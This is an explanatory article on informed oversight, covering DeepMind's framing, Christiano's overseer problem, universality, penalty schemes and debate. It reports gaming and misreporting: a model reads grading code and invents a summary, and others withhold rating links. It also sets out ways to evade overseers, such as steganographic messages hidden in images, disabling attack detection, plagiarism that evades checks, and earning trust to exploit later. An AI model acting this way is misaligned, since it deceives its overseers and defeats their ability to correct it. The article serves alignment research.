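# Informed oversight: whether full understanding of an AI's reasoning would prevent misalignment, and how far it can be reached

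## What informed oversight is

Informed oversight is the principle, in AI safety research, that people could rule out misalignment if an AI's overseer knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judged that output correctly. Misalignment here means that an AI system causes harm for reasons internal to it that its designers would not endorse. The overseer is the person, AI system or combination of the two that judges the AI's outputs.

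Google DeepMind stated the principle in this form in April 2025 and based its approach to misalignment on it. The researcher Paul Christiano had already used the name in 2016, when he posed the "informed oversight problem" of how to train an AI whose work the trainer cannot easily check. DeepMind's safety team has changed many of its methods since 2025, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still refers readers to the 2025 document for the team's overall vision.

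### The argument in steps

DeepMind's reasoning is very short. Spread out, it runs like this:

1. When a misaligned AI produces a harmful output, it does so for intrinsic reasons, meaning factors present in the AI or its training process, and its designers would not endorse those reasons.
2. Suppose the overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced the output. Then the overseer knows those reasons too.
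3. Suppose also that the overseer always judges correctly, and so endorses only outputs that deserve it.
4. Then the overseer never endorses a misaligned output.

Premise 1 is true by definition, so the difficulty is all in premises 2 and 3, which describe an overseer that nobody has yet built for any large model. The argument also works only if someone can act on the verdict, by blocking the output or training the system away from producing similar ones. Oversight of this kind is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, since a system could be well aligned without it.

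DeepMind argues for starting from such a demanding ideal because misalignment, unlike most other dangers from AI, is a property of the system itself. An investigator who wants to know whether a person is misusing a chatbot has to find out who is asking and what they plan to do, but examining the chatbot is enough in principle to tell whether it is misaligned on a given input. For this reason, DeepMind called the approach tractable in principle, though it did not know whether it would work in practice. In the most hopeful case it considered, existing methods of training on human feedback would largely suffice, and in the least hopeful, nobody could effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

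### Weights, activations and written reasoning

Most of this discussion is about large language models, which generate text and, with added tools, operate computers. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, or neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of a connection is called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Programmers don't set the weights by hand or choose the patterns the network ends up relying on.

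Developers then refine the model, in part through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they do not. The reward may come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks whether an answer is right. If the people or the software miss a flaw, they reward it along with the rest of the answer, so oversight matters during training as well as afterwards.

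Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between the words that come in and the words that go out. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about what stays up high until it meets a grinder and dry until it drowns. A model that writes out its steps considers a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean, while a model that answers at once says "sugar cube". Anyone can read a chain of thought, whereas reading activations requires special tools, but the written steps are not guaranteed to match the underlying computation.

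### What counts as knowing

DeepMind uses "know" in a very broad sense. An AI knows a factor behind its output if it could in principle predict that factor, which requires the factor to be somewhere in the system or its training. The AI doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words. It counts as knowing the factor if a probe, a small statistical model trained to detect one particular thing from another model's activations, could pick it out. Habits the AI acquired in training also count as knowledge.

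A manager with an unconscious bias may mark down job applicants with foreign names and sincerely deny doing so. Similarly, a model that assesses loan applications may contain a component that shifts the result according to the applicant's ethnicity, with no trace of this in its written explanation. Under a narrow definition of knowledge, the model would not know about the bias, and the resulting harm would not count as misalignment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a similar contrast in the brain between a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe, and the automatic processing that adjusts their posture at the same time.

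Current models carry information that they don't state. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to turn activations into plain text and a second copy to rebuild the activations from that text, reasoning that a good description should allow a good reconstruction. The descriptions indicated that Claude had registered that it was taking a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding set, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a separate test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such signs appeared 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that aren't in the original text, so the percentages are rough. Still, an overseer who read only Claude's words in the destructive-actions test would have missed something that might affect its behaviour.

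The broad definition lets premise 1 cover hidden biases and bad habits, but it also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because the overseer must recover things that the AI itself cannot report.

### Reasons inside the system and outside it

An AI can cause harm for an extrinsic reason, meaning a fact about its surroundings that it does not know. Suppose it tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. DeepMind classes this as a mistake. If the user had mentioned the funeral two messages earlier, and the AI had told the joke anyway because raters had always rewarded jokes, the reason would be intrinsic and the joke would be a small case of misalignment.

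The same goes for much larger harms. An AI might design a new compound with destructive properties that nobody foresaw, including the AI. Knowing everything the AI knew would not have helped an overseer foresee them. DeepMind leaves such cases to other precautions, such as staged deployment and independent safety checks on an AI's actions before they take effect.

The boundary between misalignment and misuse is less clear. In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described misalignment as the model doing something it knows is bad without anyone having asked it to. His guest Samuel Albanie, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the approach, accepted this summary but noted that the categories overlap, since a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to smuggle its weights out of the company.

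Suppose a company asks an AI for a plan to cut a factory's costs, and the plan would pollute a river. The overseer asks the AI to describe the plan's main side effects. If the AI answers honestly, the overseer learns about the pollution and rejects the plan. The argument does not depend on the AI being honest, though, because a decision to conceal the pollution would also be part of what went on inside the AI, and an overseer with full knowledge would find it there.

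Informed oversight requires the overseer to see much more than the AI's answer. For example, training may have favoured plans that looked cheap to raters, and the model may now neglect environmental costs out of habit. When asked about side effects, it lists none, but it isn't lying, so the overseer would have to find the habit itself. If instead the AI has no information from which anyone could infer that the factory drains into a river, the pollution is a mistake, and even a complete reading of the AI would not reveal it.

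### Two sources of misalignment

Specification gaming is one of the two main ways an AI comes to act for reasons its designers don't endorse. It occurs when the designers' specification, such as the reward or the training data, is flawed, and the AI does what scores well instead of what they wanted. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

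*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight situations in which an unintended action earns a high score. In one, the model works in customer service and must share a link through which customers rate it. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. In another, the model must summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. The grading program accepts that answer, but an overseer who followed the model's steps would reject it.

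All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Reinforcement learning for reasoning appears to increase this behaviour. In four pairs of open models, the version with more of this training gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. Explicit instructions not to exploit the flaw reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The models date from 2025 and a few of the tasks are quite artificial, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to newer systems. The effect of training is a better guide because it appeared even in situations unlike those the models had trained on.

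Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a failure in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. A standard illustration is a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that is always in the same place. When the designers move the coin, the agent skilfully makes its way to the old spot. The reward for getting the coin was correct, but during training an agent that was only trying to reach that spot would have earned the same reward.

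DeepMind's more worrying example is an AI that writes software and earns a reward when reviewers accept its code. It may learn the goal of writing good code or of getting code accepted, and both goals produce much the same work while the reviewers are careful. The two goals lead to different work once the developers trust the system and relax their checks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the general point that two goals may be impossible to tell apart by behaviour in training and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

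Albanie told Filan that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization correspond roughly to what other researchers call outer and inner misalignment. Knowing more about the output helps an overseer against specification gaming, because a judge who can see that the summary is invented will not reward it. That may not be enough against goal misgeneralization, where each output in training may be good and only the reason for it is wrong. Amplified oversight, DeepMind's more modest version of the principle, applies to one output at a time and is aimed at specification gaming.

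### Knowledge, mechanism and prediction

An overseer can "understand" an AI in several senses. Informed oversight requires the overseer to know what the AI knows, which is less than knowing how the AI works. For example, linear regression is a statistical method of fitting a line to data. A computer finds the best line far more easily than a person could by hand, but the line contains hardly any information that a person with the data lacks, so an overseer could judge it without following the arithmetic. Conversely, an engineer could trace every multiplication in a language model without knowing which of them amount to the belief that a river will be polluted.

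Informed oversight also differs from predicting what an AI will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how developers trained an agent is enough to predict its behavior in unfamiliar environments. The study covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments. Good predictions of this kind would be very useful, but someone could make them without ever looking inside an agent. An overseer might also know every reason behind one output and still be unable to predict what the system will do with a different input.

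To judge a particular output, an overseer most needs to know the reasons behind it. Shah and Farquhar mention a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. Their team investigated and found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. Someone who could predict the behaviour perfectly without knowing its cause might have taken it for a sign of a dangerous goal.

### How researchers propose to pursue it

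No overseer has this kind of knowledge of a large model, and researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Supporters of amplified oversight want AI systems to expose the reasons behind an output, mainly through debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge. Shah and Farquhar report that most of their team's work on amplified oversight now goes into versions of debate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would rather read the reasons directly from a model's activations and weights, and the most ambitious of them hope for a complete account of what a network computes.

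DeepMind's interpretability researchers have settled for less than full understanding. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features that people can try to name. The results on practical tasks were mostly negative, and the researchers now use whatever partial method helps with a given safety problem, including probes.

Some critics doubt that even complete insight would be enough, since an overseer might understand an output and still misjudge it, or see the danger and be unable to act. DeepMind's plan includes a second line of defence, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, in case the model turns out misaligned despite the oversight.

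## The argument that an overseer who knows what the AI knows can train it well

Christiano's informed oversight problem involves two agents. Agent A receives a task and produces an output, y. Agent B, the overseer, gives y a score, B(y), and a training algorithm adjusts A to produce higher-scoring outputs. B cares about the output's actual quality, U(y), but nobody can feed U into the training algorithm directly. A learns only from B's scores, so if those are wrong in a way that A can predict, training teaches A to exploit the errors.

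Christiano asked whether it is enough for B to be smarter than A. The question mattered to iterated amplification, his scheme for aligning AI, in which a more capable overseer, built from people and earlier systems, trains each new system. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) took up the problem the same year in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished it from scalable oversight, which researchers then understood as the problem of managing with little human feedback because feedback is expensive. In Christiano's problem, feedback may be easy to get, and the difficulty is that A's work is complex and possibly deceptive.

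### Why a smarter overseer can be misled

Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Suppose A writes essays using a large library, and B has time to check only a small fraction of the books. A might copy a passage from an obscure volume and reword it enough that a text search would miss it. Even if B is a far better writer and critic than A, it has to know which book to check to catch the plagiarism.

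Say an original essay by A is worth 6 out of 10, and B scores it 6. A plagiarised essay is worth only 2 but looks like an original worth 8. B is not naive and gives plagiarism a 10% chance, so it scores the essay at its expected worth:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

| Essay | True worth | Score if B lacks A's knowledge | Score if B has A's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plagiarised | 2 | 7.4 | 2 |

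If one in ten essays that look this good is plagiarised, 7.4 is the best estimate B can make. But training pushes A towards whatever scores 7.4 instead of 6, so A copies more often and the share of plagiarised essays soon rises above one in ten. B could respond by raising its estimate of the chance of plagiarism. Once that estimate passes one third, the copied essay scores less than 6 and A no longer gains by copying. At 40%, however, B would also give 5.6 to an original essay worth 8, so A would have no reason to write one.

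*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives a general condition for avoiding this. B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict the direction in which B's score is wrong. Here A can predict it, because A knows that B overrates the copied essay by 5.4 points. If B knew about the copying, A would have no error to exploit.

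Christiano later gave an example with higher stakes than a bad essay, in which an AI defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever the overseer concludes that nobody attacked the network. The AI might learn to disable whatever would reveal an attack. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still fail to recognise the sequence that did the damage.

### The oracle and the cheating strategy

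With enough time, B could read the whole library, but Christiano's toy model removes that option. It measures an agent's effort by how often the agent consults an oracle, O, which turns any string of bits into another string that looks random. Anyone can get O(x) from x with one query, but can only find x from O(x) by trying one string after another. Arbital's version replaces the oracle with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse.

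Suppose x is 100 bits long, O(x) is 200 bits long, and B wants a 200-bit string that is not O(x) for any x. The honest strategy is to toss a coin 200 times. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings are outputs of O, so the result is almost certainly acceptable. The cheating strategy is to choose an x, query the oracle once and return O(x). Both strategies give B a random-looking string. To be sure of catching the cheat, B would have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ values of x. If B had made a trillion queries a second since the Big Bang, it would have tried about a third of them.

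B therefore has to give both strings the same score, so training cannot favour the honest strategy. If anything else gives A even a slight reason to cheat, it will cheat. Taylor and colleagues describe a more concrete case in which A draws pictures of cats and B must make sure that they contain no hidden messages to a third party. In an ordinary picture, the last few bits of each pixel are more or less random. A message encrypted with the third party's public key looks just as random to anyone without the matching private key, so A can hide one in those bits and B can't detect it, however intelligent B is.

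Some outputs that are hard to check cause less trouble. If A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, B may be unable to tell whether the entries belong to a full solution, but A can prove that they do by revealing the rest, and B can easily reward it for that. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the Sudoku has a short proof that the output is good, while the picture and the string have only a short proof that it is bad. A has the proof that its output is bad but would lose reward by revealing it. Most real tasks will have arguments on both sides, so B needs some way to get A to reveal the arguments against its own work.

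### Asking A to show its work

An obvious remedy is for B to look at the reasoning behind y as well as y itself. In the oracle model this would solve the problem, because a record of A's computation would contain x. The difficulty is getting B to see and understand the reasoning.

B could require A to be a kind of model that people can understand. Taylor and colleagues mention short lists of rules that make accurate predictions in medicine. But this requirement would exclude the large neural networks that most current AI relies on, and developers who accepted it would fall behind those who did not. It would also limit B's method to one kind of architecture, when the aim was a method that works for any A.

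A separate AI could produce the explanation instead, and B could reward it for improving B's judgment. This explainer would lose nothing by exposing A, but it would start out knowing no more than B. It would have to find the book to expose the copied essay, and find x to expose the cheat. Giving the explainer access to A's internal workings might help, but someone would then have to show that it can find A's reasons in them, which is most of the original problem.

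Christiano considered having A write a report to go with y. For an essay, the report might list the works that A drew on. B would score the essay in the light of the report and add a bonus for how informative the report was. But disclosing plagiarism lowers the essay's score from 7.4 to 2, so A will disclose it only if the bonus is more than 5.4. With a bonus of 6, a plagiarised essay that A discloses gets 8, while an original essay, with little to disclose, still gets 6. A then has a reason to plagiarise so that it has something to disclose. With a bonus below 5.4, A plagiarises and doesn't disclose it, so no size of bonus makes the original essay the best choice.

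It is also unclear what the AI's report should contain. A list of the books it drew on would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture, and a report designed to reveal known offences would not cover one that nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues left open what kind of report would be flexible enough to cover all these cases.

William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to fix the bonus by giving B a memory. B scores each output using all earlier explanations but before reading the new one, and it gives a bonus only for information that it could not have worked out. The first time A plagiarises and explains how, it gets the full 7.4 and the bonus. The next time, B recognises the trick, scores the essay 2 and gives no bonus for the explanation. Since A earns its reward for each output separately, it can't gain by saving up its tricks,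 and in the long run every trick that it can explain stops increasing its reward.

Saunders acknowledged that explanations become harder to learn if each type is rewarded only once. An explanation also has to cover a whole class of deceptions, since A could otherwise make a small change and start again. The most serious weakness is that A may be able to carry out a deception for some time before it can explain it, and B can't detect this misalignment during that period.

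### Penalties that grow as detection becomes less likely

If B can't get A to reveal a forbidden action, it might still deter A from taking one. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed that B use a check with some chance, however small, of detecting forbidden actions, and set the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance. The idea comes from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain.

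For example, suppose the library holds a million books and B compares each essay with ten of them at random. If A copies from one book, B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching it. A penalty of 1,000,000 points then lowers the expected reward for copying by 10 points, from 7.4 to about −2.6. An original essay earns 6 points, so A no longer has a reason to copy, even though B reads very little of the library.

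The scheme works only if A understands the penalty before experiencing it. An AI that learned only by trial and error would hand in about 100,000 copied essays, on average, before being penalized for one. In the oracle model, B could test one random x for each string and set the penalty at around 10³⁰ points. The expected penalty would still be large enough, but no AI that learns from experience would ever receive the actual penalty.

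A may also be unsure whether an action is forbidden. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally resemble several existing books, while an essay on an obscure blog post probably won't, so A will write about the blog post even if B would much prefer Shakespeare. A also prefers actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes B's job harder.

Saunders's fix for both problems is to divide the penalty by the exact chance of detection. Let q be the chance that an action is forbidden, p the chance that B detects it if so, and K/p the penalty, where K is a constant. The expected penalty is q × p × K/p = qK, which depends only on how likely the action is to be forbidden. But B would have to know p, which Saunders called unrealistic. If B uses a figure that is certainly too low, A still has no incentive to take actions it knows are forbidden, but some of the excessive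 caution returns.

Outside the library, B also has to decide what to check. Saunders suggested looking at random locations in A's memory, or reading random pieces of advice about how A might be cheating. Most of the advice would be gibberish, and some might be worse, because it could persuade B that a safe action was forbidden.

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a task meant to make the problem testable. A must alter data so that nobody can recover a sensitive attribute, while changing the data as little as possible. B is told the attribute for half of each batch and tries to predict it for the other half. A scores well when B fails, so A gains as much from hiding the attribute where B won't find it as from removing it.

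### Universality

None of these schemes gives B what A knows. In 2019 Christiano tried to define a kind of overseer that would not have this problem. He called such an overseer universal and gave a preliminary definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, B is universal if we would trust its beliefs whatever we learned about A's beliefs.

To compare the beliefs of A and B, Christiano first has to establish what they are. He asks B for its beliefs. A might answer dishonestly or be unable to answer, so he counts every belief that some reasonable method would ascribe to it. For example, an observer could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it expects Black to win a certain line of play. Another method is to ask how an output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327, and would have returned 0 if that number were composite,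 then in this sense the program knows that 113,327 is prime. Observers can also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program. These methods will often disagree, and Christiano doesn't choose between them, because B must do at least as well as all of them.

It is tempting to demand that B be more accurate than A about everything. No overseer could manage that, because true information sometimes misleads. Someone who learns that a student passed a hard exam will usually judge the student's ability better, but will judge it worse if the student guessed the answers. Christiano therefore makes the comparison from the viewpoint of an observer, such as the people who are training A. In the observer's eyes, B epistemically dominates A if

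𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴮ, 𝔼ᴬ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴮ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴮ, 𝔼ᴬ)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is anything the observer might want to estimate, such as the worth of an essay. It is bounded if it always lies between two fixed limits.
- 𝔼ᴮ[X] is B's expectation of X, the average of its possible values weighted by how likely B thinks they are. 𝔼ᴬ stands for the expectations that a reasonable method ascribes to A.
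- 𝔼 with no superscript stands for the observer's own expectations.
- Φ(𝔼ᴮ, 𝔼ᴬ) is a piece of information about what A and B believe, and the vertical bar means "given".

Whatever the observer learns about A's and B's beliefs, the observer's best estimate of X is the estimate they expect B to have. If they learn that B puts X at about 2 and A puts it at about 8, they believe 2. The overseer in the plagiarism example doesn't meet this condition. An observer who learns that B expects the essay to be worth 7.4, and that A believes it is a copy, will trust A and value the essay at 2.

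The word "nice" restricts Φ to simple facts that someone could confirm from finitely many of the estimates, each known to limited precision. Allowing exact information would produce paradoxes. For example, suppose X is defined as 1 if B's estimate of X is below one half, and as 0 otherwise. Any exact estimate B gives will then be wrong. Christiano thought a restriction of this kind was the weakest that would avoid such paradoxes, but he was not certain that the formula was exactly right.

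No fixed overseer can dominate every system, because a more sophisticated system is always possible. Christiano therefore lets the overseer, B, grow with the system it oversees, A, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. In the idealized version, B depends only on how complex A is. For example, B might be a human judge who listens to a debate between two perfect debaters, with more rounds for a more complex A. In the practical version, B also uses A as a hint. If A is a neural network, the debaters might share its weights and activations throughout training so they can use whatever it has learned.

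Researchers have to show first that the procedure would be universal if all its parts worked perfectly, and then that shared weights or interpretability tools can make up for their imperfections. Christiano did not think any of the procedures he listed would be universal without further ideas.

### From dominance to good training

Suppose that B dominates A in the eyes of the people training it. It follows in five steps that training favours outputs they would endorse:

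1. B scores every output at its expected worth, so B(y) = 𝔼ᴮ[U(y)].
2. Training works, so A chooses the output that B scores higher. If A produces y₁ when it could have produced y₂, then B(y₁) > B(y₂).
3. Let X = U(y₁) − U(y₂), the amount by which y₁ is really better. The expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, so step 2 means that 𝔼ᴮ[X] > 0.
4. Let Φ be the information that 𝔼ᴮ[X] > 0, together with anything else the trainers might learn about A's beliefs. By dominance, 𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴮ[X] | Φ].
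5. The right-hand side is the trainers' estimate of a number that they know to be positive, so it is positive too. The trainers therefore expect y₁ to be better than y₂.

The argument depends mainly on the phrase "anything else" in step 4. Trainers using an ordinary overseer might also expect the higher-scoring essay to be better, but they might change their minds once they found out what A knew. If the overseer is universal, nothing they could find out about A's beliefs would make them regret choosing that essay. In the earlier example, B would score the copied essay 2 and the original 6, so A would learn to write original essays.

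Step 2 assumes a lot about training. The algorithm must find the higher-scoring output, and A must keep behaving in new situations as it did in training, which is a separate problem.

The conclusion is about what the trainers expect, and they could still be wrong. Christiano argues in *Towards formalizing universality* that this is good enough. People worry about a powerful AI because they have some reason to expect harm. If an argument removes that reason, they should keep looking for others, but they no longer have grounds to expect disaster. Suppose A proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the trainers have any reason to think the backdoor will work, a universal B knows about it too. A could still succeed by luck, for instance by acting on an assumption that B considers silly but turns out to be true.

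Luck is a more serious worry in training because training searches through a very large number of systems, and one of them may succeed by chance. Christiano therefore requires B to dominate the whole process, including the search. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later made a related case for examining the whole of training, not just the finished model.

### What counts as a reasonable ascription

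Although the formula is precise, it depends on the AI's beliefs, which are not precisely defined. Christiano's rule of thumb is that a method of ascribing beliefs is reasonable if the method doesn't itself do the difficult reasoning needed to reach those beliefs. For example, a program that outputs "yes" to every question will correctly answer whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be absurd to say it knows the theorem.

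Other cases are much less clear. Suppose a model makes predictions by simulating a room with two people in it, atom by atom. If the model has beliefs about the people, B has to recover those beliefs from the positions of the atoms. Christiano suggested that B look for a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people, and trust the rule if it explains enough of what B can already check. He hoped that finding such a rule would not be much harder than finding the model.

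Christiano's hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The rows correspond to facts about the world, but nothing in the program indicates which ones. B can easily verify that the forecasts tend to be right, but to know what the program knows, it must work out what the rows stand for and whether to trust them. Christiano thought that a careful enough reasoner could probably do this, but called the discussion speculative. He was more confident about an AI that designs another AI, because B could first learn what the designer knows and then see why it trusts its creation.

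One reader objected that nobody can in general deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, because different beliefs combined with different kinds of irrationality can lead to the same actions. Christiano avoids having to pick the correct ascription of beliefs by requiring B to compete with every reasonable one. But the objection then applies to deciding which ascriptions are reasonable, and he gives only examples of those.

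### Whose viewpoint decides

Dominance also depends on the observer. If an observer has just thought of a random number, B doesn't know it, and the formula fails when X is that number. For Christiano to consider B universal, B must know everything he knows. A debate with a judge called Alice would qualify only if he believed that Alice knew everything he knows. In practice, Google's engineers might conclude that, as far as they can tell, their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree.

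A reader suggested a weaker condition, under which B's estimate only has to capture everything useful that the observer could learn from Φ. Christiano found a counterexample in which a client wants one of two essays. The observer knows which one, A and B know how good each essay is, and X is the quality of the essay that the client wants. B can only estimate X by averaging the quality of the two essays. If the observer learns B's separate opinions of the essays, the observer can estimate X better than B can, so B fails the weaker condition as well.

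The observer could be someone who knows less. Christiano thought that if people with little knowledge of chemistry would expect an AI to behave well, a chemist should be fairly reassured, though the AI might still cause an accident that the chemist would have foreseen. He considered the definition's reliance on an observer a flaw and hoped a better definition would not need one. Such a definition would probably have to explain what makes a belief justified, a question philosophers have long worked on without finding an answer precise enough for this purpose.

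The definition does not yet exclude an overseer that is convincing but wrong. If B's arguments are so persuasive that the trainers would trust them whatever else they learned, the trainers will judge that B dominates A even where the arguments are false. One precaution is to show the people who make up part of an overseer only short, simple inputs, which leave less room for manipulation. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see more of a problem, and an overseer without that knowledge may not be universal.

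### How much the overseer must understand

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Christiano whether B needs all this knowledge, since B could give a low score to any action that it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that relying on such regularities may be an important part of intelligence. If B rejects these actions, A will do worse than AI systems trained without the restriction. If B accepts them because similar actions worked before, A may again know something that B doesn't, such as that the earlier actions only appeared to work. Almost any action also has some consequences that B understands and some that it doesn't, so B can't sort actions neatly into two groups.

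Dai pointed out that people who make their own decisions also approve plans with consequences they haven't foreseen. Christiano answered that people who devise a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, unless the plan comes out of a very powerful search. He considered such searches dangerous for the same reason that A is.

Dai then considered an AI that proves theorems as Ramanujan did, the Indian mathematician who reached many results by intuition. Dai guessed that B would have to reverse-engineer such a system and reproduce its reasoning. Training would then amount to writing the program by hand, one small adjustment at a time, and could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning.

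Christiano thought B's task was smaller than that. B may rely on an intuition because it has worked, and can test whether it has by comparing its past results with proofs. The difficulty arises when the process behind the intuition contains information that these tests don't reveal. At worst, the process might produce true statements to earn B's trust and plan to exploit that trust later. Dai worried that B might have to assign almost 50% probability to the hypothesis that a process is truthful only where B can check it. Christiano questioned the figure and added that such a process would be catastrophic only if it was also working to push the system off course.

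Dai suggested that B might need to understand a model only well enough to rule out malign behaviour. Christiano instead required B to understand which facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to malice, but not everything the model does. He gave linear regression as an example of a method whose workings an overseer can safely ignore. A large neural network learns far more from its training data than linear regression does. Christiano acknowledged that even an overseer with access to the same data has no obvious way to guarantee that it knows everything the network learned. Researchers now study this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

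## How amplified oversight brings out an AI's reasons

Amplified oversight asks for much less than knowledge of everything in a system. It asks for good feedback on one output at a time, and DeepMind defines "good" by imagining an ideal judge. The feedback should be as good as a person could give who

1. understood all the reasons why the AI produced that output, and
2. could reflect on the decision without limit.

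No real judge meets these conditions. If the AI is better at the task than the person judging it, it will often act for reasons that the person would never notice. Under amplified oversight, AI systems would find those reasons and break them down until a person can check them. DeepMind keeps people in the process so that human values still determine what counts as good, though AI systems may take over parts of the judging as people come to trust them.

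Most researchers call amplified oversight "scalable oversight". DeepMind changed the name because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025).

### What the smaller aim gives up

A verdict on one output covers only that output. Suppose an AI drafts contracts honestly for every client except one, and the overseer happens to check only the other clients' contracts. The overseer would judge each of those contracts correctly and still miss that the AI is misaligned.

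Amplified oversight targets specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, because an AI can learn the wrong goal even from correct scores. DeepMind leaves that failure, and bad behaviour in rare situations that never came up in training, to other methods, including AI monitors that need less compute and can check far more outputs.

In return, the overseer doesn't have to decipher a whole neural network. Developers already train models on a score for each output, so a better score fits into existing training. This approach also doesn't restrict how the network works inside, unlike the earlier suggestion of using only models simple enough for people to read.

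### From ratings to critiques

Some tasks need no amplification, because a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or a program can check it. For many others, people can recognise a good result even if they couldn't produce it themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control its joints well enough to do one, but anyone can see whether it landed. Developers rely on this ability when they ask people to compare a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the AI to get high scores from the reward model.

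Human ratings stop working when the output is too long or its flaws are too subtle. DeepMind's example is an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Suppose page 400 of a 3,000-page contract gives the buyer the right to cancel if deliveries are late, but a definition of "late" on page 2,100 excludes delays at the supplier's own factories, which makes the right almost worthless. A lawyer who takes two minutes a page needs 100 hours to read the contract once, and may have forgotten page 400 by page 2,100. A rater with one afternoon will mostly score how professional the contract looks, so training will teach the AI to produce that appearance.

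A second AI, trained to find flaws, could quote the two passages side by side. The lawyer would then need only a few minutes to see the problem. In experiments that DeepMind cites, AI critiques helped people find problems in summaries and bugs in code.

The lawyer still has to decide whether to believe the critique. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on DeepMind's fact-checking assistant, Bridgers (2024) described how raters can do better on average with an assistant because it helps them when it is right, even if they do worse than they would have alone when it is wrong.

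Jain and colleagues later measured this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters about 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving those sentences to raters increased overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing the raters the search results and quotations the AI had found increased it to 91.3%. Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Even this evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, so the best design may soon change. Checking one sentence is also far easier than checking a contract, where the rater may be unable to tell whether the evidence is complete.

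### Debate

If a critique can be wrong, someone should be able to criticise it, and that criticism may need an answer too. Irving and colleagues turned this into a game:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful, true information.
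4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the contract example, debater A defends the contract and debater B says that the right to cancel is worthless, quoting pages 400 and 2,100. A replies that a clause on page 2,600 overrides the definition. A judge who saw only the critique would never have heard of that clause, and might have rejected a good contract. B then quotes a sentence showing that page 2,600 applies only to deliveries abroad. The judge reads it and decides for B, having read four short passages out of 3,000 pages. Neither side can invent a passage, because the judge can look up anything they quote.

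B has to establish only one flaw. In human debating competitions, speakers lose points for leaving an argument unanswered, so the best tactic may be to raise as many arguments as possible. Irving and colleagues instead want the judge to consider only the disputed point, to keep debates short.

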